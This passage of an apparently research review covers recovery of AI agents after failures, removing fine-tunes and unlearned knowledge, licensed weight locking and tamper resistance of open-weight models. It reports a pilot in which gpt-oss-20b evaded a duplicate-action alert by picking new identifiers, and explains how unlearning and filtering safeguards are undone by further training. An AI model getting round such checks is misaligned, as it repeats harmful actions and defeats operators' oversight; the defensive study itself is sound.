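In a pilot on 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov had gpt-oss-20b label each change with an identifier of its choosing, and the software returned the stored result whenever an identifier was reused. Harm occurred in six cases without this system and in five with it. When the software also blocked changes that bypassed the system, harm occurred in seven. The model usually gave the repeated action a new identifier. In one version of the test, the software raised an alert three times when the model reused an identifier with different details, and each time the model got past the alert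 by choosing another identifier. The pilot is too small to rule out a benefit, and a better prompt might help, but relying on the model to choose identifiers seems unwise.

Alternatively, the software can calculate the key from the content of the call. Sah and colleagues did this in UndoBench, and acknowledge that this method treats identical calls within a task as the same action. Trofimov and Novikov checked how it would have worked in their recorded runs. Depending on how strictly the software compared the calls, it would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but in none of the six that consisted of a new mistake.

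Matching changes by content alone would also have picked out changes that the task required in 30 of the confirmed cases. For example, an agent empties the cart after the shop rejects an order, then adds the same product again for the next attempt. The second addition looks like a duplicate, but the order can't go through without it. This matters less for payments, where a company could ask a person to confirm an identical second transfer. Content alone is not a reliable way to identify duplicates in shopping carts and other lists that people add to repeatedly.

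A more thorough solution would avoid partial changes by holding a block's changes until the whole block succeeds, much as Cordon stages file edits. Trofimov and Novikov consider this promising but did not test it.

### Injected and natural failures

UndoBench can show that the lost confirmation caused the duplicates, because each run has a twin in which the confirmation arrived. It can also change one thing at a time, as when the researchers made every service recognise keys. But it can't show how often any of this happens. The number of duplicate payments a company should expect is

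payments × share that lose their confirmation × share of those that the agent repeats

and UndoBench measures only the last factor. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 payments a year and repeat 53% of those that lose their confirmation. If one confirmation in 10,000 goes missing, the company pays twice about five times a year. If one in 100 does, it pays twice about 530 times. Only the company's own records, or its payment provider's, can show which is closer.

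Recorded failures, unlike experiments that inject every fault, can be used to estimate how often a failure is followed by a harmful recovery. Applying Trofimov and Novikov's sample rates to all their candidate cases gives about 310 harmful recoveries in 13,988 runs, or roughly one in 45. This estimate applies to AppWorld and its mix of mostly older agents, and a company with different tasks could see a very different rate.

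Natural failures also reveal kinds of harm that test designers did not anticipate. A lost confirmation mainly leads an agent to repeat an action, so a test built around it will find duplicates. In AppWorld, a third of the harmful recoveries were not duplicates. However, the AppWorld cases began with errors in the agents' own code, so they provide no evidence about lost confirmations, and a sample of this size could easily miss a rare but serious failure.

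### Restoring a checkpoint

The remaining experiments concern agents that return to a checkpoint after a crash or at a user's request. The checkpoint may restore the agent's conversation, its files or even its whole computer, but not the bank's records, so the agent may treat a payment it has already made as one it still has to make.

Developers often rely on idempotency keys here too, but Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that this assumes the restored program will send an identical request. A language model may generate a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment. Setting the model to avoid random choices doesn't reliably help, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output. In a small test with a simulated bank, all ten runs that restored a checkpoint paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore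 did.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager approves one deletion and the agent carries it out. If the agent is then restored to its state just after the approval, it holds the approval again and has no memory of using it. A service that checks only whether the approval is genuine will accept it a second time, as happened in both of the researchers' trials. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse, because restoring the agent did not reset the list.

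How often checkpoints cause such problems depends heavily on the task. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent systems and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run. In 2.3% of the 1,735 runs, the restored agent had no record of something it had already done outside the system. The rate is low mainly because few of the tasks had lasting effects on outside services.

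Other mismatches were far more common. In 67% of runs the checkpoint left out something the agent needed later, and in 28% it combined parts saved at different times. An agent might then remember that a file passed its tests after the restore brought back an older, untested version. Wu and colleagues counted any mismatch that could have changed the outcome of the task, so these percentages aren't rates of actual damage. E2B, which saves an agent's entire virtual machine, had neither problem.

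Recovery can fail whether an agent saves its checkpoint before or after it acts. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource such as a server, and interrupted each one between the action and the saving of the checkpoint. When the agent acted first, recovery failed in 90 of the 96, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved first, recovery failed in 93, because the checkpoint recorded an action that had never happened. The researchers always interrupted at the worst moment, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, without help from the service, a developer can only choose whether to risk making a payment twice or not making it at all.

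### What the frameworks do

Most developers use a framework instead of writing this recovery code themselves. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested whether five such frameworks keep track of completed work. The main tests used a simple program, not a language model. The program performed an action, stopped and resumed, while a separate ledger counted how many times the action happened.

| Framework | What happened when a task resumed |
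|---|---|
| LangGraph | It didn't repeat completed work after a pause for approval, but did after a crash |
| CrewAI | It repeated completed work, although its documentation on checkpoints says it won't |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | One way of pausing preserved completed work; another repeated the steps before the pause, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph | After a crash in the middle of a step it refused to resume, so it repeated nothing and finished nothing |
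| AutoGen AgentChat | Restoring a saved state repeated nothing |

When Khan included other properties, such as whether a framework refuses to save invalid data, no two of the five frameworks behaved alike. A developer who moves a working payment agent from one framework to another could therefore introduce duplicate payments without changing the logic of the task. In one CrewAI test, the framework's final count was correct, but the ledger showed that a step had run twice. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have had to discover the duplicate charge.

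In LangGraph, a single approval could also trigger an action more than once when several copies of the program resumed the same paused task at almost the same time. In the largest test, 16 copies carried out the action a total of 16 times in each of the ten repetitions. This could presumably happen by accident if two servers both pick up the same waiting task. Sending the same approval again after the task had finished had no effect, as intended.

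Going back to correct an approval could also repeat the mistake. Khan returned to a point where LangGraph had asked for a decision and gave a different answer. The framework saved the new answer but used the old one. In a test with a real model, the agent carried out the approved action again with the original details.

Khan tested versions from July 2026, and later ones may behave differently. He also developed a tool that fixes several of these faults. He had not yet released its code or the tests, so others could not easily check the results. But the tests are simple and repeatable, and several of them reproduce bugs that users had already reported. They show that the faults exist but do not measure how often users run into them.

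### Recording effects and replaying their results

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint, so that restoring the agent doesn't erase it. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log:

1. If the request has the same purpose as a recorded one and differs only in details such as the reference number, the software returns the stored result and doesn't contact the bank.
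2. If the amount or the recipient has changed, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
3. If the request would reuse a spent permission, it warns the agent before the request goes out.

This would avoid the main weakness of keys based on exact content, because a new reference number would no longer make an old payment look new. But the comparison could mistake a new payment for a repeat, or a repeat for a new payment. If a customer owes two identical instalments, returning the first receipt leaves the second unpaid. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built the system, and they acknowledge that the model doing the comparison could make mistakes or be deceived.

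The log also has to contain the payment. If the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives, there is no result to store, and the agent again can't tell whether the payment went through. The software could reduce the risk by recording its intention to pay before it contacts the bank. If it then found an intention without a result after a crash, it would check with the bank before doing anything else. If the bank offers no way to check and doesn't recognise keys, it is probably safest for the agent to stop and leave the question to a person who can look at the account.

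## Experiments on removing a fine-tune from a model

How easily a provider can remove a fine-tune that it ran, or let a customer run, by mistake depends on where the change is stored. The provider can easily delete a separate variant or detach an adapter. But if it has merged the change into the model's weights and then trained them further, nothing separate is left to delete.

### Variants on the provider's servers

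OpenAI's customers can delete a fine-tuned model with a single command. According to OpenAI's *Delete a fine-tuned model*, only someone with the Owner role in the customer's organisation can do this, and the service then confirms the deletion. OpenAI doesn't specify there whether it also erases the weights and any backups, or whether it could restore the model. In the Assistants API, another OpenAI product, data stays on the servers for 30 days after a customer deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Your data*, so a confirmation of deletion doesn't always mean that the data has gone.

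Deleting the variant also leaves behind what the customer needs to make it again. OpenAI stores uploaded files and records of fine-tuning jobs separately until someone deletes them. It also keeps abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How do you delete a finetune model (especially the failed ones)?*, deleting the model does not change the list of past jobs. A provider undoing a mistaken fine-tune should therefore also withdraw the customer's permission to fine-tune, or the customer could submit the same file again.

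Providers can take milder measures than deletion. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists separate commands for granting and removing permissions on a saved checkpoint of a fine-tuned model, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* lists blocking individual users as a possible response to abuse. These seem better first steps while a provider is still investigating, because it can easily restore access if the customer did nothing wrong. Providers can also catch harmful models before anyone uses them. In documentation from 2025, Microsoft describes testing each fine-tuned model for harmful responses before customers can deploy it.

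Variants also stop working when the provider retires the base model. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. It is withdrawing the right to train new variants in stages. Organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost it in May 2026, inactive customers lost it in July, and the remaining customers will lose it on 6 January 2027. Variants they have already trained will keep running until the base model is retired. This is considerate towards customers, but it would also leave a dangerous variant in use. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, with an exception for safety or compliance concerns.

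When one provider retires a model, another can keep serving it. Microsoft, which also hosts fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, lists 31 March 2027 as their retirement date. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same file with both providers would still have a working variant at Microsoft 11 weeks after OpenAI's stopped working.

### Adapters

The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers. LoRA leaves a table W as it is and trains two much smaller tables, A and B, whose product is added to W whenever the model runs:

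W + BA

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, a typical setting, the adapter's matrices A and B contain 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. The software adds their product, BA, to W without changing W itself, so detaching the adapter restores the base model exactly, without a backup.

Developers sometimes merge an adapter by storing the sum W + BA as the new table, which makes the model slightly faster. If they have kept BA and haven't trained the model since, they can subtract it to recover W, apart from small rounding errors. Keeping a copy of W avoids these errors.

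Keeping adapters separate helps less if one was trained on top of another. Suppose a company attaches an adapter trained on a client's private data, then trains a second adapter for safety while the first is active. The company can detach the first adapter at any time, but the safety adapter was trained only with the first one attached and may behave differently without it.

### When later training has built on the change

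Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, studies the harder case, where safety training follows fine-tuning on private facts. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on a client's secret project codes, then train it to refuse questions about them. If the client leaves and wants the codes removed, restoring the checkpoint from before that fine-tune would also remove the safety training. The company wants the model that the safety training alone would have produced.

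It does not work to record how the weights changed while the model learned the codes and then subtract that change from the final weights. An invented model with only two weights shows why. Suppose learning the codes adds 4 to each weight, and safety training moves the first weight halfway towards 10 and adds 3 to the second.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After learning the codes | 4 | 4 |
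| After the safety training | 7 | 7 |
| Target: safety training without the codes | 5 | 3 |

Subtracting 4 from both final weights gives (3, 3), which misses the target. Subtracting any other amount from both also fails, because the two results are always equal and the target's two weights are different. The safety training halved the codes' effect on the first weight and left their effect on the second unchanged, so the effect remaining in the final model is (2, 4) rather than (4, 4).

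Sweeney's method estimates this transformed change by repeating the safety training from a mirror image of the original starting point. In the example, the company starts from (−4, −4), and the same safety training leads to (3, −1). Subtracting this from the final model, (7, 7), gives (4, 8), and half of that is the estimated change, (2, 4). Subtracting the estimated change from the final model gives exactly (5, 3).

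The answer is exact here only because the invented safety training follows a very simple rule. Sweeney proves that in real training, subtracting the true transformed change leaves an error at most proportional to the square of the original change, provided the training is smooth enough and uses the same data in the same order. Halving the original change would therefore cut this limit to a quarter. Plain subtraction generally leaves an error proportional to the change itself, however much of it the company subtracts. The mirror run only estimates the transformed change, which adds a further, usually smaller, error.

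To allow for these errors, Sweeney adjusts the two parts of the subtraction separately:

edited weights = final weights − λM − γR

M is the original change, and R, the "sidecar", is the transformed change minus the original. In the example, M is (4, 4) and R is (−2, 0). Setting γ to 0 gives plain subtraction, and setting both λ and γ to 1 subtracts the transformed change. The software tries 24 combinations of λ and γ. It rejects any that leave the secrets too easy to recognise, damage the model's other skills or weaken its refusals. From the rest, it chooses the combination that makes the model refuse most strongly.

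### The test and its limits

Sweeney ran 20 trials on each of three open-weight models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In each trial, the model learned 64 random codes tied to invented projects and was then trained to refuse questions about them. Sweeney measured forgetting by whether the edited model still ranked the true code above 31 decoys. A second score measured how strongly the model refused, with 0 for the unedited model and 1 for the target.

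Both plain subtraction and the new method reduced recognition of the codes almost to chance. The new method preserved refusals better in all 60 trials, by an average of 0.33 to 0.44 points depending on the model. It also did better in all 70 trials of a repeat with new data, which included a model with 8 billion weights. Some trials shared data, so they were not independent, but the result held when Sweeney grouped those trials together.

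This is good evidence that plain subtraction loses some of the safety training, but weaker evidence that the method recovers the target model, because the software chose the edit that produced the strongest refusals on one set of prompts and the main score measured refusals on another. The chosen values of γ also look odd. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, the software chose 2 in 14 trials and −0.5 in six, never the theoretical value of 1. In the repeat, it chose −0.5 more often. Sweeney attributes this to differences in local conditions between trials, but the choices suggest that the theory explains the failure of plain subtraction better than the success of the chosen edits.

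The method's practical value is also doubtful. It needs the checkpoints from before and after the model learned the codes, and a full repeat of the safety training. A company that has the earlier checkpoint and can repeat the training could start from that checkpoint instead and get the target model itself, rather than an approximation, at about the same cost. Sweeney edits the released model to preserve characteristics it acquired during its particular history. That might matter to a company that has already tested and integrated the model, but the experiments don't measure the benefit.

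Sweeney leaves several cases for future work, including larger adapters, multiple sources of private data, repeated rounds of safety training and attackers who try to extract the secrets. The memory and the safety training were in the same rank-8 adapter, so detaching it would have removed both. Random codes are easier to test for than ordinary private facts, which a model may be able to infer from other information.

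### Retraining from checkpoints

Retraining without the unwanted data is the most reliable way to remove its influence, but for a large model it can be extremely expensive. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) reduced the cost by planning for deletion in advance. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), works as follows:

1. Split the training data into shards, and train a separate model on each.
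2. Within each shard, add the data one slice at a time and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by a vote.
4. To delete an example, return the model that learned it to the checkpoint before its slice, and retrain from there without it.

The other models were not trained on the example, so they need no changes. On two fairly simple datasets, this method was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as retraining everything.

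The saving shrinks when many people ask for deletions at once. With 20 equal shards, one request affects one model. If ten requests fall on shards at random, they affect an average of

20 × (1 − 0.95^10) ≈ 8

models, and 50 requests affect about 18. SISA also suits groups of small models better than a large language model, which learns much of what it can do from having all the data in one place.

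Returning to a checkpoint works well for removing a fine-tune. If the unwanted fine-tune was the model's last training, the provider only has to load the checkpoint from before it. If other training followed, the provider also has to repeat that training, which might take an hour for a small safety adapter and months for a model that has gone through many further stages.

### Whether removed knowledge returns

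Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by changing the existing weights until the model no longer produces the unwanted material. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to assign that material a lower probability. When Sweeney tried it on the secret codes, they became harder to extract, but refusals were severely damaged. The average refusal score over five trials was −43, meaning refusals weakened by 43 times the gap between the unedited model and the target. A gentler method, negative preference optimisation, scored −1.3. A third, RMU, barely affected refusals but left the codes easy to recognise. Sweeney did little to tune these methods, so the comparison may understate how well they can work.

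Even when unlearning seems to work, the knowledge may only be hidden. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, took models that had undergone unlearning and trained them on small amounts of public or loosely related text. The models recovered material they had apparently forgotten, including book passages that weren't in the new training text. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that a small amount of fine-tuning on unrelated material restored most of the hazardous knowledge that the unlearning method RMU had seemed to remove.

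These results matter even without an attacker, because a provider that removes a client's data and later fine-tunes the model for a new purpose could bring some of that data back without noticing. A convincing test would give the edited model and one that never saw the data the same further training, then compare how quickly each learns to produce the removed facts. If the edited model is faster, some of the data's influence probably survived. The comparison is necessary because any model can learn a fact that appears in the new data.

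Sweeney tested the models immediately after the edit and didn't train them again, so the results don't show whether the edit would last through further training. Few studies of agents that learn from their own experience test this either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which drew on a pool of 683 papers, found little work that checks whether a repair still holds once the agent resumes learning.

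### Descendants

The effects of a fine-tune can also persist in other models and in an agent's stored notes. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a support agent on an outdated 90-day refund policy, and one of the agent's conversation summaries records that customers have 90 days to return goods. The shop then deletes the fine-tuned model and switches the agent back to the base model. The base model was never trained on the old policy, but it reads the summary and continues to offer 90-day refunds.

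Deleting a fine-tuned model doesn't remove its changes from a model it was merged into. If a developer averages the weights of two fine-tuned models, the merged model contains half of each one's fine-tuning change. The developer can subtract half of the unwanted change if it has kept a copy of that change and hasn't trained the merged model since. If the developer instead trained a new model on the unwanted model's answers, there is no recorded change to subtract, and the developer would probably have to retrain the new model without those answers.

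According to OpenAI's policy, as quoted in the forum thread *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?*, the company does not share customers' fine-tuned models with other customers or use them to train other models. This policy does not cover what customers do with those models' outputs.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends tracing the unwanted influence through memories, summaries, search indexes, skills, cached plans and shared files as well as model weights. Before deleting anything, the company should stop the agent from using the suspect items and record which were derived from which, because deletion may destroy the only evidence of where else to look. Afterwards, it should list the derived items it repaired and tested, and the stores it couldn't inspect. This seems the right standard, since an attack can succeed through any single route the repair misses.

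There is little evidence that anyone can reliably remove a fine-tune from a model. The survey describes a system called SafeEvolve, which retires skills an agent has written for itself if they turn out to be unsafe. In the tested runs, the agents didn't retrieve the retired skills again, but the test didn't cover other files or skills derived from them.

Preparing for a rollback before adopting a change should make the rollback easier. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes first trying each change on a limited share of the work and keeping everything needed to reverse it, which may include the earlier configuration, a snapshot of the agent's memory and the versions of its tools. A short trial also leaves less time for descendants of the change to accumulate. Lonkar has not tested the proposal on a real agent.

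### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has avoided the difficulty of removing data from a model by ordering companies to delete the model itself. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The orders cover models developed even partly with the data, so neither company could keep a model by trying to remove the data's influence from it.

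The FTC went further in its 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same.

Checking that a company has deleted a particular file is much easier than checking that no copy remains. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC can also ask for records, and could in principle compare a company's training logs with its storage and check that its services no longer use the model. None of this would reveal a copy on an employee's laptop. Testing the company's other models might uncover traces of the data, but the unlearning experiments suggest that finding none wouldn't prove the models were free of it.

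Compliance therefore depends heavily on the company's own records and its fear of penalties. Even an honest company may not know what it has to delete if it never recorded which models it trained on the data.

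## Experiments on weights that can be locked after release

A developer could switch off weights it had already supplied if they depended on something it still controlled. Researchers have tried to create this dependence by leaving a small but essential part out of the weights file, or by encrypting the file so that only a protected processor can decrypt it. Neither method works for open-weight models, so other researchers have tried to make those models hard to misuse.

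### Withholding part of the weights

In *Efficient Low-Latency Dynamic Licensing for Deep Neural Network Deployment on Edge Devices*, Pham Van, Tran and colleagues (2020) proposed selling one model at several levels of quality. The developer stores the weights in an online database and sends each customer only those the licence covers. In one example, withholding some first-layer weights from free users lowers a small network's accuracy from 98% to 70%. The scheme limits which weights customers receive but doesn't remove weights they already have, so a paying customer who cancels may still have the full set on her device.

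Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, use missing weights as a lock. Their system, AdaLoc, works as follows:

1. It ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their weights and selects the top 5%.
2. It saves the positions and values of those weights as a *key*, and sets the weights to zero in the model file.
3. An authorised user unlocks the model by writing the values back.
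4. When the owner fine-tunes the model, only the weights in the key change. The other 95% stay the same.

The last step fixes a weakness of earlier locks. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the model, and afterwards the model often works without the key. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with ResNet-152, an image classifier. They locked a version trained on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it for three other tasks:

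| Task | AdaLoc, with key | AdaLoc, without key | Three earlier locks, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 10 categories | 92.6% | 10.0% | 82–90% |
| Photographs, 10 categories | 91.3% | 10.0% | 80–93% |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 88.9% | 1.0% | 76–87% |

Without its key, the AdaLoc model did no better than guessing. When authorised users changed only the key, models lost little accuracy on most image tasks but sometimes lost more on language tasks. One language model classified the sentiment of tweets with 66% accuracy, compared with 75% after ordinary fine-tuning.

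The lock also held up fairly well when the researchers retrained the locked model with up to 20% of the relevant data. Accuracy recovered to at most 28% on the clothing task and 6% on the task with 100 categories. But the researchers didn't test other ways of restoring the model, relying instead on an analysis of an earlier lock. They also didn't consider attackers who exploit the simple and now public rule for choosing the key.

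These tests used only classifiers, including image models and language models such as BERT and RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues warn that the abilities of generative models may be spread more widely across the weights, so the method might work less well on a chatbot.

The AdaLoc paper leaves key rotation (replacing keys regularly) and revocation to future work. This is a large gap, and it is hard to fill because 95% of the weights never change. A customer who saved an old key can combine it with the locked file and run that version indefinitely, so a new key protects only later versions. AdaLoc could make a stolen file useless to a thief who never had the key, but it can't stop a former customer who copied the key from running the model. Preventing that would require a way for customers to use the key without being able to read it.

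### Keeping the key in protected hardware

Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a region that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or change. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how someone can check remotely what is running in that region. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer, producing a statement called an attestation. A developer can compare the fingerprint with the one it expects before sending any secrets.

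*Amulet* (2025) runs a provider's model on a customer's device, using a protected region of that device. The region first proves its state to the provider's server. The device then downloads the encrypted weights, and the decryption key goes directly into the protected region. The device's graphics chip is faster but sits outside the region, so Amulet scrambles the weights before sending them to the chip and unscrambles the results.

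*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes an earlier system of this kind, MLCapsule (2021). It also describes Slalom (2019), which uses protected hardware to hide the user's data but exposes the model's weights to an ordinary processor. A developer who wants to keep control of a model therefore has to check whether the hardware protects the weights as well as the user's data.

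For revocation to work, the protected region must need a fresh licence from time to time, in addition to the decryption key it receives once. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) develops the idea of tying a licence for weights to one device, so that the customer can't move the weights to another, and presents this as new. *AttestLLM* (2025) uses a timer in the protected region that regularly requests evidence that the device is running the approved model, and stops the application if no answer arrives in time. This timer could be adapted to require a fresh licence.

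The protection can be cheap, but this depends on how the customer uses the hardware:

- On Nvidia's Hopper chips, *From Models to Services* (2026) puts the overhead below 7% for most queries to language models, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts.
- On the newer Blackwell chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. They work at Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in the lower figure.
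- Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped models in and out of a Hopper chip's memory. The chip processed 45–70% more without protection, so protection reduced its output by 31–41%. Most of the loss came from encrypting and decrypting models as they loaded.

A customer who runs one model all day would probably barely notice the delay, but one who switches between many models might not accept it. These benchmarks measure speed, so they don't show whether a developer could reliably switch off a model it had supplied.

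The hardware also has known weaknesses. *From Models to Services* lists side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as how long a computation takes, and transient-execution attacks, which exploit traces of work that a processor started and then discarded. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't prove that it is safe, so a program with a bug that leaks the weights would still have the expected fingerprint.

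Weights are also harder to protect on a customer's hardware than on the developer's own servers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses protected hardware mainly as a defence against people who break into the servers that run a model. A customer who owns the machine can spend months taking it apart. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is unclear whether current AI chips could resist physical attempts to extract their keys.

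### What happens when a licence expires

The most detailed proposals for expiring licences concern AI chips rather than models. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a licence is a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used this up, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets another licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the licence could name the chip, give an expiry date and carry a regulator's signature. It could arrive on a physical drive, so the chip would never need an internet connection. According to the same paper, licences added to current chips through software updates are very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state.

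Similar rules could apply to weights. Suppose a hospital runs a developer's encrypted model on its own protected server, under a seven-day licence that the server renews every day. The developer then discovers that it approved the hospital by mistake. The developer could send an order to stop the model, but the hospital could disconnect the server before the order arrived. The developer can only be sure of refusing the next renewal, so the model could run for another six to seven days, until its current licence expires.

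More generally, if a licence lasts L days and the server renews it every r days, a customer whose access is revoked can keep running the model for up to L days. If the developer's licensing service breaks down, honest customers can keep running their models for at least L − r days, which is six days in the example. With a one-day licence and hourly renewals, the developer could end access within a day, but an outage of just over 23 hours might stop the model in every hospital. Fast revocation therefore conflicts with tolerance of long outages, however good the hardware is.

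An offline server also needs a clock that its owner can't change. If the hospital can set the date back, the licence never expires. A limit on the number of answers avoids this problem, but a customer could save its allowance and use it months after the developer wanted the model off. Combining an expiry date with a limit on use would be safer. The record of use must also survive a restart, or the owner could restore the server to an earlier state and regain a used-up licence, much as a restored agent regained a spent approval in the test by Zheng and colleagues.

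When the licence runs out, the protected region should erase the decrypted weights and refuse to decrypt the file again. The encrypted file stays on the hospital's server, so the developer can correct a mistaken revocation simply by issuing a new licence. But a hospital that relied on the model would be without it until then. A developer might prefer to let some functions continue for a short time, although this would also help a customer it had good reason to cut off.

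### When someone has already extracted the weights

An expired licence stops only copies that check for a valid one. Suppose an administrator at the hospital extracts the decrypted weights in March, and the developer revokes the licence in April. The hospital's official model stops within a week, but the extracted copy still runs on any suitable computer because it has no licence check. The developer is then in the same position as if it had published the weights, except that fewer people may have them.

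A watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a model's owner, could help prove where a leaked copy came from. But as Wang and colleagues point out, it doesn't stop anyone from using the copy. Someone can also imitate a model without its weights by training another model on its answers.

The risk of a leak increases with the number of customers. If 200 customers have a protected copy, and each independently has a 1% chance of extracting the weights, the chance that at least one succeeds is

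1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Licensed weights therefore seem better suited to a few known customers, whom the developer can also inspect and sue, than to a mass market.

### Limiting what a copy can do

A developer that can't recall a released model can still try to make the copies less dangerous. This works only if the safeguards survive further training by whoever holds the weights, a property called *tamper resistance*. Tamper resistance is a partial substitute for recall, and developers have to build it in before release.

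Most safeguards added to a finished model fail within a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start by filtering its training data. As a harmless substitute for that knowledge, they used biology questions on topics related to biological weapons. A filter flagged any document that contained at least two words from a list. In the stronger version, they removed every flagged document, which was 8–9% of the training data. In the weaker version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

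O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, then tried to teach them the missing biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards could withstand. The filtering caused no visible loss of other skills. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the main existing safeguard in the comparison. This matters because many people fine-tune open-weight models for innocent reasons, and some publish the results.

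The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They expect good training data to be the larger obstacle, since the biology dataset they used belongs to a collection that cost over $200,000 to produce. But only one person has to pay for this, because anyone who restores the knowledge can publish the new weights.

Filtered models can also use facts that someone gives them, for example through a search tool. A safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text reduced this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied facts. Filtering also seems better at removing specialised knowledge than tendencies such as writing abusive text, which requires no special facts. The tests used multiple-choice questions and fairly weak models, so it isn't clear how well the results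 apply to the strongest open-weight models.

For hosted models, the ability to use supplied facts could be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. The provider could then cut off a user's access to that knowledge as easily as to any other online service. This seems a promising way to apply custody to part of what a model knows, though the researchers didn't test it.

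### Why missing knowledge is not a guarantee

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the idea that removing information from a model makes it slow to relearn that information. Their argument relies on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a × b gives the same answers with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But in a small training step, its output changes in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The second version therefore learns about 50 times as fast, even though it has had no extra training.

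The researchers rewrote the Deep Ignorance models in a similar way, without changing what the models could do at the start. They then trained each version on the biology questions for 293 updates:

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
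| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model removed its disadvantage on the training questions. Slowing down the unfiltered model made it look about as resistant as the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the biology. Rosati and colleagues write that, after accounting for such rewriting, filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect".

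This goes further than their evidence. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, although with only three runs of each, the gap could be chance. They had also sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, so some of the advantage of filtering might return if they tuned both. The 293 updates are also far fewer than the 10,000 steps in the original study. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that their result limits what developers can certify and doesn't show that filtering is useless.

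The result about certification is stronger because it comes with a proof. A certificate here would guarantee that relearning takes at least a certain number of training steps. Suppose a model multiplies its input, which is always 1 or −1, by a number a, and the right answer is the input itself. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it always answers 0 and contains no information about the right answers. Yet a single training step can set a to 1, making every answer right. So a measurement showing that a model no longer contains the information can't by itself guarantee that relearning takes more than one step. Dangerous biology is much harder to learn than this, but a guarantee would need evidence about how a model learns as well as what information it contains.

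The same problem affects models that have already undergone unlearning. In one run with a small language model, rewriting the weights cut the steps needed to recover the removed skill from 280 to 25.

### Gradient sealing

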